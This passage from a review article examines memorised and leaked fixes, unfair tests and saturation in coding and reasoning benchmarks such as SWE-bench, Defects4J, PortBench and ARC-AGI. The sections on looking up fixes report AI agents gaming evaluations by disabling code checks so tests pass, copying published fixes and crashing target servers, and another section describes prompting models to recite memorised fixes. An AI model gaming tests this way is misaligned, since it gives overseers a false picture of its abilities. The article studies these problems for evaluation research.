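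This selection could account for nearly all of StarCoder2's drop but not all of Llama's, because it can never lower an average by more than 10 points. It probably matters less for Claude and GPT-4o, which repaired most of the included bugs reliably. Neither model dropped on GitBug-Java, where the same selection applied, so memory of the original code is a reasonable explanation for their drops on Defects4J. But the 37 and 17 bugs from GitBug-Java are too few to rule out a drop of 4 or 5 points there. For the four open models, whose familiarity with the code could be measured, the drop tended to be larger on more familiar code, with rank correlations between 0.17 and 0.40.

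By contrast, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, took their results as a sign that eight open code models understood the Defects4J bugs instead of reciting fixes. They made gradually stronger changes to the models' prompts, all small enough that a person would ignore them, and recorded the largest sudden drop in answer quality. On Defects4J the drop was 0.2 to 0.4 on their scale, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on other repair benchmarks.

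Other readings are possible. A model that has memorised a fix thoroughly may still reproduce it after a few characters are altered, and a large drop may mean that the model never understood the problem, as Djiré and colleagues point out. Their result still counts against the assumption that Defects4J must be the most memorised benchmark because it is the most popular.

Researchers still use Defects4J in late 2026, and some of their arguments for doing so are weak. *ASAD* (2026), which presents a debugging system, reports that its models repaired at most 32.5 per cent of the bugs. It argues that they had not simply retrieved memorised fixes, since they would then have repaired nearly every bug. But models that had memorised only a third of the fixes could produce the same score. *CausalRepair* (2026) uses a better check, testing its repair system on rewritten Defects4J bugs. The system fixed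 289 of them, compared with 97 for a baseline that used DeepSeek's model alone. Memorised fixes should help both, so they are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

### How a SWE-bench task works

SWE-bench's makers built its tasks from GitHub, the site where many open-source projects keep their code. Users report a bug or request a feature by opening an issue. A programmer then proposes a change, called a pull request, which usually contains both new code and new tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how this history becomes a task:

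1. The makers choose a resolved issue from one of 12 Python projects and restore the code to its state before the fix.
2. They run the project's tests with and without the fix. Tests that fail without it and pass with it show whether a solution works. Tests that pass both times show whether a solution breaks anything else.
3. The model receives the text of the issue and the old code, but not the tests.
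4. The model edits the code. It solves the task only if every test in both groups then passes.

In one task from the mathematics library SymPy, a user reports that the function `kernS` crashes on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The new test calls `kernS` with this expression and checks that it returns the right result.

A repair tool on Defects4J has access to the failing test, so it can pass the test without fixing the bug. SWE-bench prevents this by hiding the tests, but a model can then fix the bug and still fail because of a requirement it was never given. In one task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the issue reports that the library ignores a setting called `copy`. The hidden test requires a warning with the exact wording that the programmers agreed on while discussing the pull request, so a model that only makes the setting work fails.

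### Choosing the 500 Verified tasks

In 2024, OpenAI and SWE-bench's makers tried to remove such tasks. They hired 93 Python developers to examine 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 for how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject a correct solution. A task was removed if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale or reported another major problem.

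This strict rule removed 68.3 per cent of the tasks and left about 540. The developers had judged the tests unfair in 61.1 per cent of all tasks and the issue too vague in 38.3 per cent, and some tasks had both problems. OpenAI then chose 500 of the remaining tasks to form SWE-bench Verified. It kept as many as possible that would take a programmer more than an hour and filled the other places at random.

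GPT-4o solved 33.2 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 16 per cent of the original SWE-bench. Some of the increase came from Verified's larger share of easy tasks. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as they should if the developers had mainly removed tasks that no model could solve.

The announcement also warned that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks, which came from public GitHub projects. Removing unfair tests did not reduce this exposure.

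### Tests that reject correct solutions

By early 2026 most leading developers reported scores on Verified. In February, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would stop doing so. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flaws in the benchmark.

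It examined 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the 138, or 82 tasks:

| Fault | Tasks | Share of the 138 audited | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests demand details that the issue does not mention | 49 | 35.5% | 9.8% |
| Tests also check for functions that the issue does not request | 26 | 18.8% | 5.2% |
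| Other faults | 7 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| Total | 82 | 59.4% | 16.4% |

OpenAI selected tasks that a strong model often failed. Unfair tests are a common reason for failing, so the other 362 tasks probably contain a much smaller share of this kind of fault, and the engineers' findings do not show that most of the benchmark is faulty. The 16.4 per cent is a minimum for the whole benchmark, and it is higher than the earlier estimate of 5 to 10 per cent in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*.

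One of the faulty tasks is to make the code checker Pylint show Python type hints in its diagrams. The tests import `get_annotation`, a function from the original fix that the issue doesn't mention, so a model that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails. Another task comes from a pull request that fixed three problems in a SymPy function. The task describes only one of them, but the tests check all three.

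These faults nearly explain the slow progress. A score of 80.9 per cent leaves about 96 tasks unsolved. If these included all 82 faulty tasks, a better programmer could have solved only about 14 more, and the highest fair score would be 83.6 per cent. By this reckoning the benchmark was close to saturation, although the score seemed to leave almost 20 points of room for improvement.

But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests require a new setting called `edit_only`, which the issue does not clearly specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added `edit_only` around version 4.1 and concluded that the hidden tests would check for it.

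Tests can also be too lenient. The research organisation METR asked project maintainers to review solutions that had passed the automatic tests, written by several models from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. The maintainers also reviewed the original human fixes for comparison. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that they would have rejected many of the models' solutions. Maintainers have standards beyond working code, so some of the rejected solutions may still have fixed the bug. But the reviews show that a model scoring 80 per cent would not settle 80 per cent of issues without further human work.

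### Asking models to recite the fixes

The `edit_only` case led OpenAI to search more widely for memorised fixes. It had GPT-5 question three models from different companies: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had the description, tests and original fix for every task. In up to 15 exchanges per task, it tried to get the other model to reveal details, for example by presenting the request as a memory game or supplying the opening words of the reply. Another model rated how much new information the replies revealed. The strongest cases were also checked for hints that GPT-5 had given away, and OpenAI staff read the examples the company published.

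Gemini produced a close version of a task's description and the exact change to two lines of code from only the task's ID. GPT-5.2 was given part of a sentence from an issue about logging in without a username. It named the right file and function and wrote the new condition exactly, including a check for a missing password that was not in the excerpt.

The published example from Claude is weaker evidence. Claude quoted a comment and four lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy. But the fix deleted those lines, so they came from the old program, which a model can read during the test anyway. Claude was also told in the question that the fix stopped the behaviour those lines produced.

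The other two examples show that the models were trained on the fixes or on later versions of the code that include them. Removing every copy of SWE-bench from the training data could still leave the fixes in, because every later release of Django contains the corrected code.

It is much harder to say how much this raised scores. OpenAI did not report how many of the 500 fixes a model could recite. A model that can recite a two-line fix when prompted for it may not recall it while working on the task, or may be able to work it out without recalling it. Memory matters most when a test requires an arbitrary detail, such as the name `edit_only`, because a model cannot deduce which name a programmer chose. If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 of the nearly impossible tasks from memory, they added 6.2 points to its score. But it may have solved some by lucky guesses, some may have been easier than the reviewers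 thought, and memory may also have helped with ordinary tasks.

OpenAI went further and wrote that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen. Its evidence makes this plausible for the last few percentage points but doesn't establish it for the rise from 33 to 81 per cent. To measure the effect, researchers would need a new set of tasks built in the same way, like GSM1k, which Zhang and Da's team built for school mathematics.

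### Looking up fixes during the test

An agent with internet access can look up a fix it hasn't memorized. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, searched its records of past tests for agents that had cheated. There were too many records for people to read, so CAISI had language models check them against a list of known ways to cheat.

*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, published by Hamin and Edelman in late 2025, reports that some agents working on SWE-bench Verified looked at newer versions of the project on GitHub or installed them with a package manager. This produced a successful solution in at least 0.1 per cent of the records. In at least another 0.2 per cent, the agent succeeded by disabling checks in the code so that the tests would pass. If each record covers one attempt at one task, these minimum rates add up to between one and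 two tasks in a full run of 500. Cheating was more common on a set of security tasks, where agents succeeded in at least 4.8 per cent of the records by crashing the target server instead of using the intended weakness.

All of these figures are lower bounds, since the reviewers may have missed cases. They also describe the models and settings CAISI had used up to then. A later review of another benchmark found a far higher figure.

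### SWE-bench Pro

In the February announcement, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) built at Scale AI to reduce the risk of leaked answers. Its 1,865 tasks are longer and come from two kinds of source. Some come from companies' private code, which should not be in any public training data. Others come from open-source projects with copyleft licences, which may discourage companies from training on the code because anyone who distributes a modified version must share it on the same terms. Only 731 of the tasks are public.

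OpenAI's interrogation method found fewer and milder signs of memorization in the public tasks, and no model reproduced a complete fix. The public tasks still neared saturation quickly, with the best score rising from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months.

In May 2026 the company Datacurve published an audit of the grading, along with a benchmark of its own. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* describes the method. Datacurve picked 30 tasks at random, let ten model set-ups try each one three times, and had a language model judge whether each solution really worked. SWE-bench Pro's tests rejected correct solutions 24 per cent of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5 per cent of the time. (Datacurve's own site gives 25 and 8 per cent.)

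If errors were equally likely for every model, one that truly solved a share *p* of the tasks would score

0.76*p* + 0.085(1 − *p*).

Two models that solved 60 and 70 per cent of the tasks would score 49 and 56 per cent, so their 10-point difference would shrink to about 7. A perfect model would score only 76 per cent. The best reported score had passed that by July, so either the tests must reject the best models' correct solutions less often, or the sample of 30 tasks was unusually bad. Datacurve also had an interest in the result because it was promoting a competing benchmark, for which the same method gave error rates of 1.1 and 0.3 per cent.

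OpenAI then audited all 731 public tasks and came to a similar view. Verdent's *What is SWE-bench Pro* dates the audit's publication to 8 July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code for each one, and a researcher then made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286, and their review found 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation less than five months after making it.

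This 30 per cent is a share of the whole public set, so it is best compared with the 16 per cent for Verified, not the 59 per cent. The comparison is still rough, because OpenAI's earlier audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed and so would have missed most tests that are too lenient. In SWE-bench Pro, the agents judged such tests to be the main fault in 4.1 per cent of the tasks, and the engineers in 9.4 per cent.

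The best model scored 80.3 per cent, or 587 solved tasks, but the agents counted only 531 sound tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Lenient tests can explain about 30 of those passes. By the engineers' count, it passed at least 105 broken tasks, and lenient tests can explain about 69. Both counts leave roughly 30 passes, about 4 or 5 points of the score, on tasks with unfair tests or misleading descriptions. The model may have used the surrounding code to guess what the tests required, remembered the fix or looked it up.

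Another audit suggests that looking up fixes was common. Hyrax's *63% of Top SWE-Bench Wins Were Lookups, Not Solves* (2026) reports that Naman Jain of Cursor, which makes a programming tool, examined 731 transcripts of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max and found that the model had retrieved the existing fix from public sources in 63 per cent of its successes. When Cursor deleted the projects' history and cut off the internet, the score fell by 14 points.

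The 14 points are a better measure of how much the look-ups helped than the 63 per cent. At a score of 80 per cent, for example, 63 per cent of the successes would account for about 50 points, well above 14, so the model could evidently solve most of those tasks without the published fix and copied it because that was easier. Still, 14 points is far more than the gap between most competing models. It is also many times the rate that Hamin and Edelman found on Verified, probably because the models and their access were different.

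None of this evidence concerns the 1,134 tasks that Scale AI withheld. Comparing a model's gains on the public tasks with its gains on withheld tasks from the same kind of open-source project would come close to Böhme's test for overfitting.

### New tasks and tasks without a published fix

One way to test models on bugs that weren't in their training data is to keep collecting recent ones, but such a set soon goes out of date. The bugs in GitBug-Java date from January to October 2023, and GPT-4o's training data ends in October 2023. Models with more recent training data may have seen all the fixes. De Koning and colleagues also warn that even when a bug is dated after a model's training data ends, copies of its fix or tests can appear elsewhere, and that keeping the set current takes a lot of manual work.

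New pull requests have the same grading problem as old ones, because programmers write tests to check their own change, not every other way of solving the problem. A benchmark refreshed monthly from GitHub would contain fewer leaked fixes but about as many unfair tests.

Datacurve's benchmark, DeepSWE, avoids both problems by using new tasks instead of existing fixes. Datacurve wrote 113 tasks for 91 active open-source projects in five programming languages and did not submit the solutions to the projects. In a conference talk listed by AI Engineer (2026), Datacurve's James Shi presented writing new tasks as the benchmark's defining choice. SWE-bench Pro draws its much larger collection from only about 40 projects, so a model that knows those projects well has a bigger advantage there.

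The makers also wrote the tests by hand to check what the program does, regardless of how its functions are named. According to Epoch AI, the agents work in sealed environments without internet access and attempt each task four times. The tasks are also longer, with reference solutions averaging 668 lines of code, compared with 120 for SWE-bench Pro.

GPT-5.5 ranked first when the DeepSWE benchmark appeared in May. Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE*, an entry in a database of benchmark results, now covers 68 systems and lists the benchmark as not saturated. But the benchmark's tasks are fixed, so developers can still tune their models to them, and published solutions can end up in later training data.

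Writing tasks by hand also keeps benchmarks small. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes the September 2026 version of another new benchmark, which has only 34 tasks. They include rewriting the version-control program git in the language Zig, and an agent has up to 20 hours for each. If every task were marked right or wrong, a score of 50 per cent on 34 tasks would have a standard error of almost 9 points, compared with about 5 for DeepSWE's 113 tasks and about 2 for the 500 in Verified. Repeating the attempts reduces the effect of chance within each task, but not the effect of which tasks the makers chose. A benchmark this small can show that agents have become much better at long projects, but it often can't show which of two leading models is ahead.

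## Hidden tests for language models: DeepSeek V4 and ARC-AGI

Testers can also keep a benchmark's tasks secret. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, used two withheld benchmarks when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, in April 2026. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which had come out about two months earlier. CAISI (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier.

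### Nine benchmarks, two of them withheld

CAISI committed itself to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not choose them by their results. The list has nine benchmarks in five fields:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract reasoning, withheld) | 79% | 63% | no score | 46% |
| PortBench (software, withheld) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
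| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (maths) | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (maths) | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (maths) | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |

PortBench, which CAISI built, tests whether a model can rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language. The score is the share of hidden test cases that the new version passes. ARC-AGI-2 consists of visual puzzles. GPT-5.4 mini has no ARC-AGI-2 score because CAISI had technical problems with that run. DeepSeek's hacking score is an estimate from part of the tasks.

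DeepSeek trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points on the first three benchmarks, none of which appeared in DeepSeek's own report. On the other six, it was ahead on four and never more than 5 points behind. CAISI's chart of this contrast compares the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen with those from CAISI's list on which DeepSeek lagged. CAISI fixed its full list in advance, but used the results to choose which benchmarks from that list to chart.

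To combine the benchmarks, CAISI gives each model one ability, θ, and each task one difficulty, δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

It then finds the values that best fit all the results, weighting each field equally. On the resulting scale, DeepSeek has 800 points and Opus 4.6 has 999, which means Opus has about three times the odds of solving a given task. A single ability value can't show that DeepSeek was better at contest maths and worse at rewriting programs. The size of the lag also depends on the weights. ARC-AGI-2 is the only benchmark of the nine in its field, so it counts for about as much as the three maths tests together.

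### Other explanations for the gap

CAISI did not call this pattern overfitting, but a model tuned to familiar public tests would produce it. A developer could also produce it without tuning the model or misreporting any score, just by choosing which scores to publish. Suppose a model trails its rival by 5 points on average, and the difference varies from test to test with a standard deviation of 8 points. If the developer publishes only the better half of the results, the model will seem about 1 point ahead. On the other half, it will trail by about 11.

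DeepSeek trailed by nearly as much on the hacking exercises, which come from a public platform, as on the withheld tests. A public test can also show such a gap, as long as the developer has neither tuned the model to it nor chosen to report it.

PortBench also seems to measure something different from SWE-bench Verified, where models fix reported problems in existing Python projects. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a July report on another Chinese model with downloadable weights, adds three models to the comparison:

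| Model | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 90% | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
| Opus 4.8 | 87% | 61% |
| Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 74% | 44% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% |

Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, and CAISI cited the model's low PortBench score as evidence against that ranking. But OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini has almost the same pair of scores as the two Chinese models. If the drop from the first column to the second is a sign of overfitting, then OpenAI overfitted GPT-5.4 mini about as badly, and Anthropic overfitted Opus 4.8 nearly as badly.

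Developers may have tuned their models to SWE-bench, but a simpler explanation for much of the pattern is that PortBench is harder and spreads the models further apart, as the new ImageNet pictures did with image classifiers. The unfair tests in SWE-bench Verified also lower the best models' scores, which narrows the differences at the top. But difficulty alone should not change the models' order, and Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the public benchmark but trails it by 17 on the hidden one. Either the two tests require different skills, or developers have tuned some models to SWE-bench more than others.

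Test settings could also account for part of the gap. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to check that its copy of the model worked properly. This gives some assurance for question-and-answer tests, but PortBench scores also depend on the software that runs the model as an agent and on a limit to how much text the model may read and write. CAISI found that even on maths questions, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower without its developer's recommended prompt.

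Chance is a less likely explanation. CAISI gives DeepSeek's PortBench score an uncertainty of 5.4 points, which is enough to explain its lead over GLM-5.2 but probably not a 16-point deficit.

Comparing scores on a public and a hidden test set of matched difficulty would separate the effect of tuning from other causes. CAISI could divide PortBench at random, publish one half, and later compare each new model's gains on the two halves. ARC-AGI-2 already has such a pair, since its makers publish 120 puzzles calibrated to about the same difficulty as the semi-private ones, but CAISI reported only the semi-private score.

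### ARC-AGI's three levels of secrecy

François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to test whether a system can solve new problems instead of recalling answers. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and people can solve them without special knowledge.

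The organisers, now a nonprofit called the ARC Prize Foundation, divide the puzzles by who may see them. As *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) recounts, the original benchmark had 800 public puzzles and 100 private ones, and the semi-private set came only in mid-2024. The numbers for each version are:

| Version | Public | Semi-private | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 800 | 100 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 1,120 | 120 | 120 |
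| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | 25 | 55 | 55 |

Anyone can download the public puzzles. The organisers use the semi-private ones to test commercial models, which means sending them to the companies' servers. ARC Prize requires the companies to agree not to keep the data, but concedes that some may leak over time. Only a few trusted parties have access to the private set, which the organisers use to score their annual contest on Kaggle.

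During the contest, entrants see their scores on the semi-private set, and the organisers use the private set only for the final ranking. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) count 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams that year, about ten per team. The winner scored 24 per cent. At that level, luck alone could raise the best score among ten equally good entries by up to about 6 points, which is why the final ranking uses other puzzles.

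Entrants also have a limited computing budget, which ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* lists as $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. That is too little to try huge numbers of answers with a large model. Entrants must publish their code before they receive their official private scores, so others can check a winning program for tricks that work only on these puzzles.

Outside the contest, developers can ask the organisers to verify a score. The organisers accept it only if the public and semi-private scores agree to within 10 points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. The 3-point limit is tight. If the puzzles in the two ARC-AGI-2 sets were random draws, the difference between a system's two scores would have a standard error of 6.5 points at a score of 50 per cent, and a system without overfitting would fail the check nearly two times in three. Matching the difficulty of the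 sets reduces this chance variation, but it would have to reduce it by about three-quarters for such systems to pass reliably.

Similar scores on the two sets are also ambiguous, because a system that had memorised both would show no gap. ARC Prize therefore treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign that the semi-private puzzles have leaked.

### Training on lookalike puzzles

A model can be well prepared for hidden puzzles without having seen any of them. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the newest version, describes a simple way to do it:

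1. Have a model invent new puzzles in the same format.
2. Have it solve them, and check the solutions automatically.
3. Train it on the reasoning that led to correct solutions.
4. Repeat, for millions of puzzles if necessary.

If the invented puzzles cover the possible rules densely enough, most hidden puzzles will resemble something the model has practised. Chollet and colleagues believe that developers of leading models did something like this with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, "accidentally or intentionally". Their published evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC-AGI or colours, yet its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses for those numbers.

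This shows that the model had learned from ARC-AGI material, but not how much the material helped. The colour code has been public since 2019, so a model could learn it from other people's programs and discussions. Chollet and colleagues say they can't measure the effect on scores.

They call it a new form of overfitting, but it is closer to what Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call "training on the test task". Some entrants do it openly, including the 2025 winners, who relied heavily on generated puzzles.

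Training on lookalike tasks also makes CAISI's result harder to interpret. By the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were all publishing ARC-AGI scores for their new models, so they had a reason to prepare for the format. DeepSeek's report on V4 did not use ARC-AGI-2. Some of V4's 17-point deficit against Opus 4.6 on the semi-private set could therefore come from less practice, in which case the result would overstate the American lead. Testers could check this by giving all the models the same practice first, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did with maths problems. They could train DeepSeek's model themselves because its weights are downloadable, but they would need the American companies' help to train the others.

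### Puzzles that differ from the public ones

The foundation changed both the task and the way it divides the sets. An ARC-AGI-3 puzzle is a small game on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. The makers kept only games that at least two out of ten people could finish the first time they saw them. They also checked that the games were not variations on one another, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

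The 110 hidden games are deliberately built on different mechanics from the 25 public ones, so practicing on lookalikes of the public games should help less. But because of this difference, a gap between a system's public and hidden scores is no longer evidence of overfitting.

The makers also tried to show that preparation for particular games does not carry over to others. They hired researchers to build harnesses, which are programs that manage a model's memory, tools and instructions, using three of the public games, and then tested the harnesses on all 25. On a variant of one game, a harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97 per cent, but on another game it left the score at 0. Neither game was among the three the researchers had used, so the harness did transfer to one unfamiliar game, although *ARC-AGI-3* treats the results as clear evidence that gains on familiar games do not transfer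 to new ones.

Scores depend on the number of moves. If a typical successful human player needs *h* moves for a level and the model needs *a*, the model's score for that level is

(min(1.15, *h*/*a*))².

A model that needs twice as many moves as the human gets 25 per cent, and one that needs five times as many gets 4 per cent. The testers stop the attempt beyond about five times the human's moves. A model can therefore raise its score a lot by wasting fewer moves, even if it finishes no extra levels. Later levels count for more.

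### From under 1 per cent to 100

At the launch in March 2026, the best model, Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent on the semi-private games. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 per cent (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, 2026). OpenAI suspected that the test settings were lowering its score, so it let the model keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next and condense its history when it grew too long (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol then finished all six levels of a public game in which no leading model had got past the first.

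The foundation now reports two kinds of score. Under the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Under a "provider adapter", it uses its own company's system for keeping its reasoning. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September, GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning level scored 62.7 per cent in the first way and 98.6 in the second, on the same hidden games. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the figures from early December:

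| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | no score given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Settings alone changed scores by 30 to 48 points, more than any gap between DeepSeek and Opus 4.6 in CAISI's evaluation. The comparison applies better to PortBench than to ARC-AGI-2, where a model returns one grid and has no earlier moves to track.

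Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25 per cent on the private puzzles, up from the previous winner's 24 per cent, and four teams passed 85 per cent. The winning programs can't have looked up the answers, because they run offline and their authors never saw the puzzles. Training on similar puzzles may have raised the scores, but the programs would still have learned to solve new puzzles of this kind. Hidden benchmarks can therefore saturate like public ones. The foundation plans ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027.

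### What secrecy costs

Each use of a hidden test can expose it a little. For its September report, the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games at several reasoning levels under both harnesses, and every run sent the games to OpenAI's servers. Apart from its agreements with the companies, the foundation protects the test mainly by releasing a new version about once a year.

CAISI runs DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models on servers it rents, so those companies never receive its tasks, but it reaches OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services. A leak of PortBench would therefore be more likely to help the American models, which would widen the gap that CAISI reports. There is no evidence that a leak has happened.

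The main objection to a test like PortBench is that outsiders can't check it. They have to trust CAISI, which keeps the test and belongs to a government with an interest in the outcome. CAISI is part of NIST, the standards agency of the US Department of Commerce, and the government's AI plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. When NIST announced an earlier evaluation in September 2025, in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous.

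CAISI can reply that it chose its benchmarks in advance and described its settings. Outsiders can repeat the public part of its work because they can download DeepSeek's model. Some of its findings also went against the department's message. For example, DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs. None of this lets outsiders check the PortBench scores.

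The ARC Prize Foundation takes donations from AI companies and publishes the donors' names. Three outside academics review its methods, though not every result.

Hiding the tests also makes a benchmark's mistakes harder to find. Auditors found the unfair tests in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro because they could read the tests, but only CAISI could discover any similar faults in PortBench. Unfair tests are less likely for porting a program than for fixing a vaguely described bug, since the original program shows what the new one should do, but test writers can still make errors.

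It can be hard to establish even how difficult a hidden test set is compared with the public one. The ARC-AGI-3 paper describes the public games as much easier than the hidden ones, while the foundation's testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games and 7.8 per cent on the semi-private ones, which fits the paper better. But one model's scores aren't enough to settle the question, and outsiders can't play the hidden games. Publishing part of a test makes it easier to correct. OpenAI could demonstrate the effect of the two settings because the foundation publishes its testing code and 25 of its games.

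Developers also have unequal access to hidden tests. The foundation chooses which models to verify, and commercial providers normally need more than $10 million in monthly revenue to qualify. It argues that such companies are under commercial pressure to make models that work beyond one benchmark. Smaller developers can submit open-source systems, but the foundation verifies only a few of them. Its policy limits each run on the semi-private set to $10,000, yet the GPT-6 Astra runs cost between $17,000 and $48,000 each. Selected companies can also have a model tested before its release, and the foundation may publish the score up to 30 days after the release. These companies can learn how a model does on the hidden games while they still have time to change it, although the foundation says its tests are not a development tool.

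## A study of saturation in 60 language-model benchmarks

ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles are close to saturation, although contest entrants never see them. Akhtar and colleagues asked how common saturation is and which kinds of benchmark resist it. They compared the leading scores on 60 text-only benchmarks for language models, the oldest more than nine years old.

An earlier study had mapped plateaus on a larger scale, but without a numerical test for saturation. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing from a public database. Only about half of them had results from three or more dates. For 654 benchmarks there was enough data to plot how the record score changed over time, sometimes by several measures, and software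 sorted the 1,079 curves by shape:

| Shape of the curve | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then a plateau | 378 | 35% |
| Plateau, then a jump | 241 | 22% |

A plateau can mean that models have reached the highest possible score, that methods have stopped improving, or that researchers have lost interest in the benchmark. The curve's shape alone doesn't show which. The 241 curves that jumped after a plateau are a reason not to abandon a benchmark as soon as its scores stop rising. Some of those jumps may only reflect missing results, though. Ott and colleagues estimate that the database held only about a third of published record scores, and a steady climb with a few results missing can look like a plateau followed by a jump.

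### The saturation index

Researchers still define saturation in different ways. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) counts a benchmark as saturated if more than half of the tested models score above 80 per cent. By that rule, a benchmark with scores spread evenly from 81 to 99 per cent would be saturated, although it separates the models well.

Akhtar and colleagues instead require that the best models be statistically indistinguishable and close to the benchmark's ceiling; a stagnant benchmark meets only the first condition. Their index compares the best score, *s*₁, with the fifth-best, *s*₅, on a test of *n* items:

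SE = √((*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅))/√*n*)

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅)/SE

*S* = e^(−*R*²)

The index *S* is 1 if the first and fifth models tie, and it approaches 0 as the gap between them grows. Akhtar and colleagues call values below 0.01 very low, 0.01 to 0.3 low, 0.3 to 0.7 moderate, 0.7 to 0.9 high, and 0.9 or above very high.

The usual standard error has *n* where this one has √*n*. Akhtar and colleagues made the change because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise almost always appear unsaturated. The choice matters a great deal. Take a test of 500 tasks with a best score of 80.9 per cent, as SWE-bench Verified had when its scores levelled off in early 2026, and suppose that the fifth-best model scored 77 per cent (an invented figure):

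| | With √*n* | With *n* |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the gap | 12.2 points | 2.6 points |
| *R* | 0.32 | 1.51 |
| *S* | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Saturation | Very high | Low |

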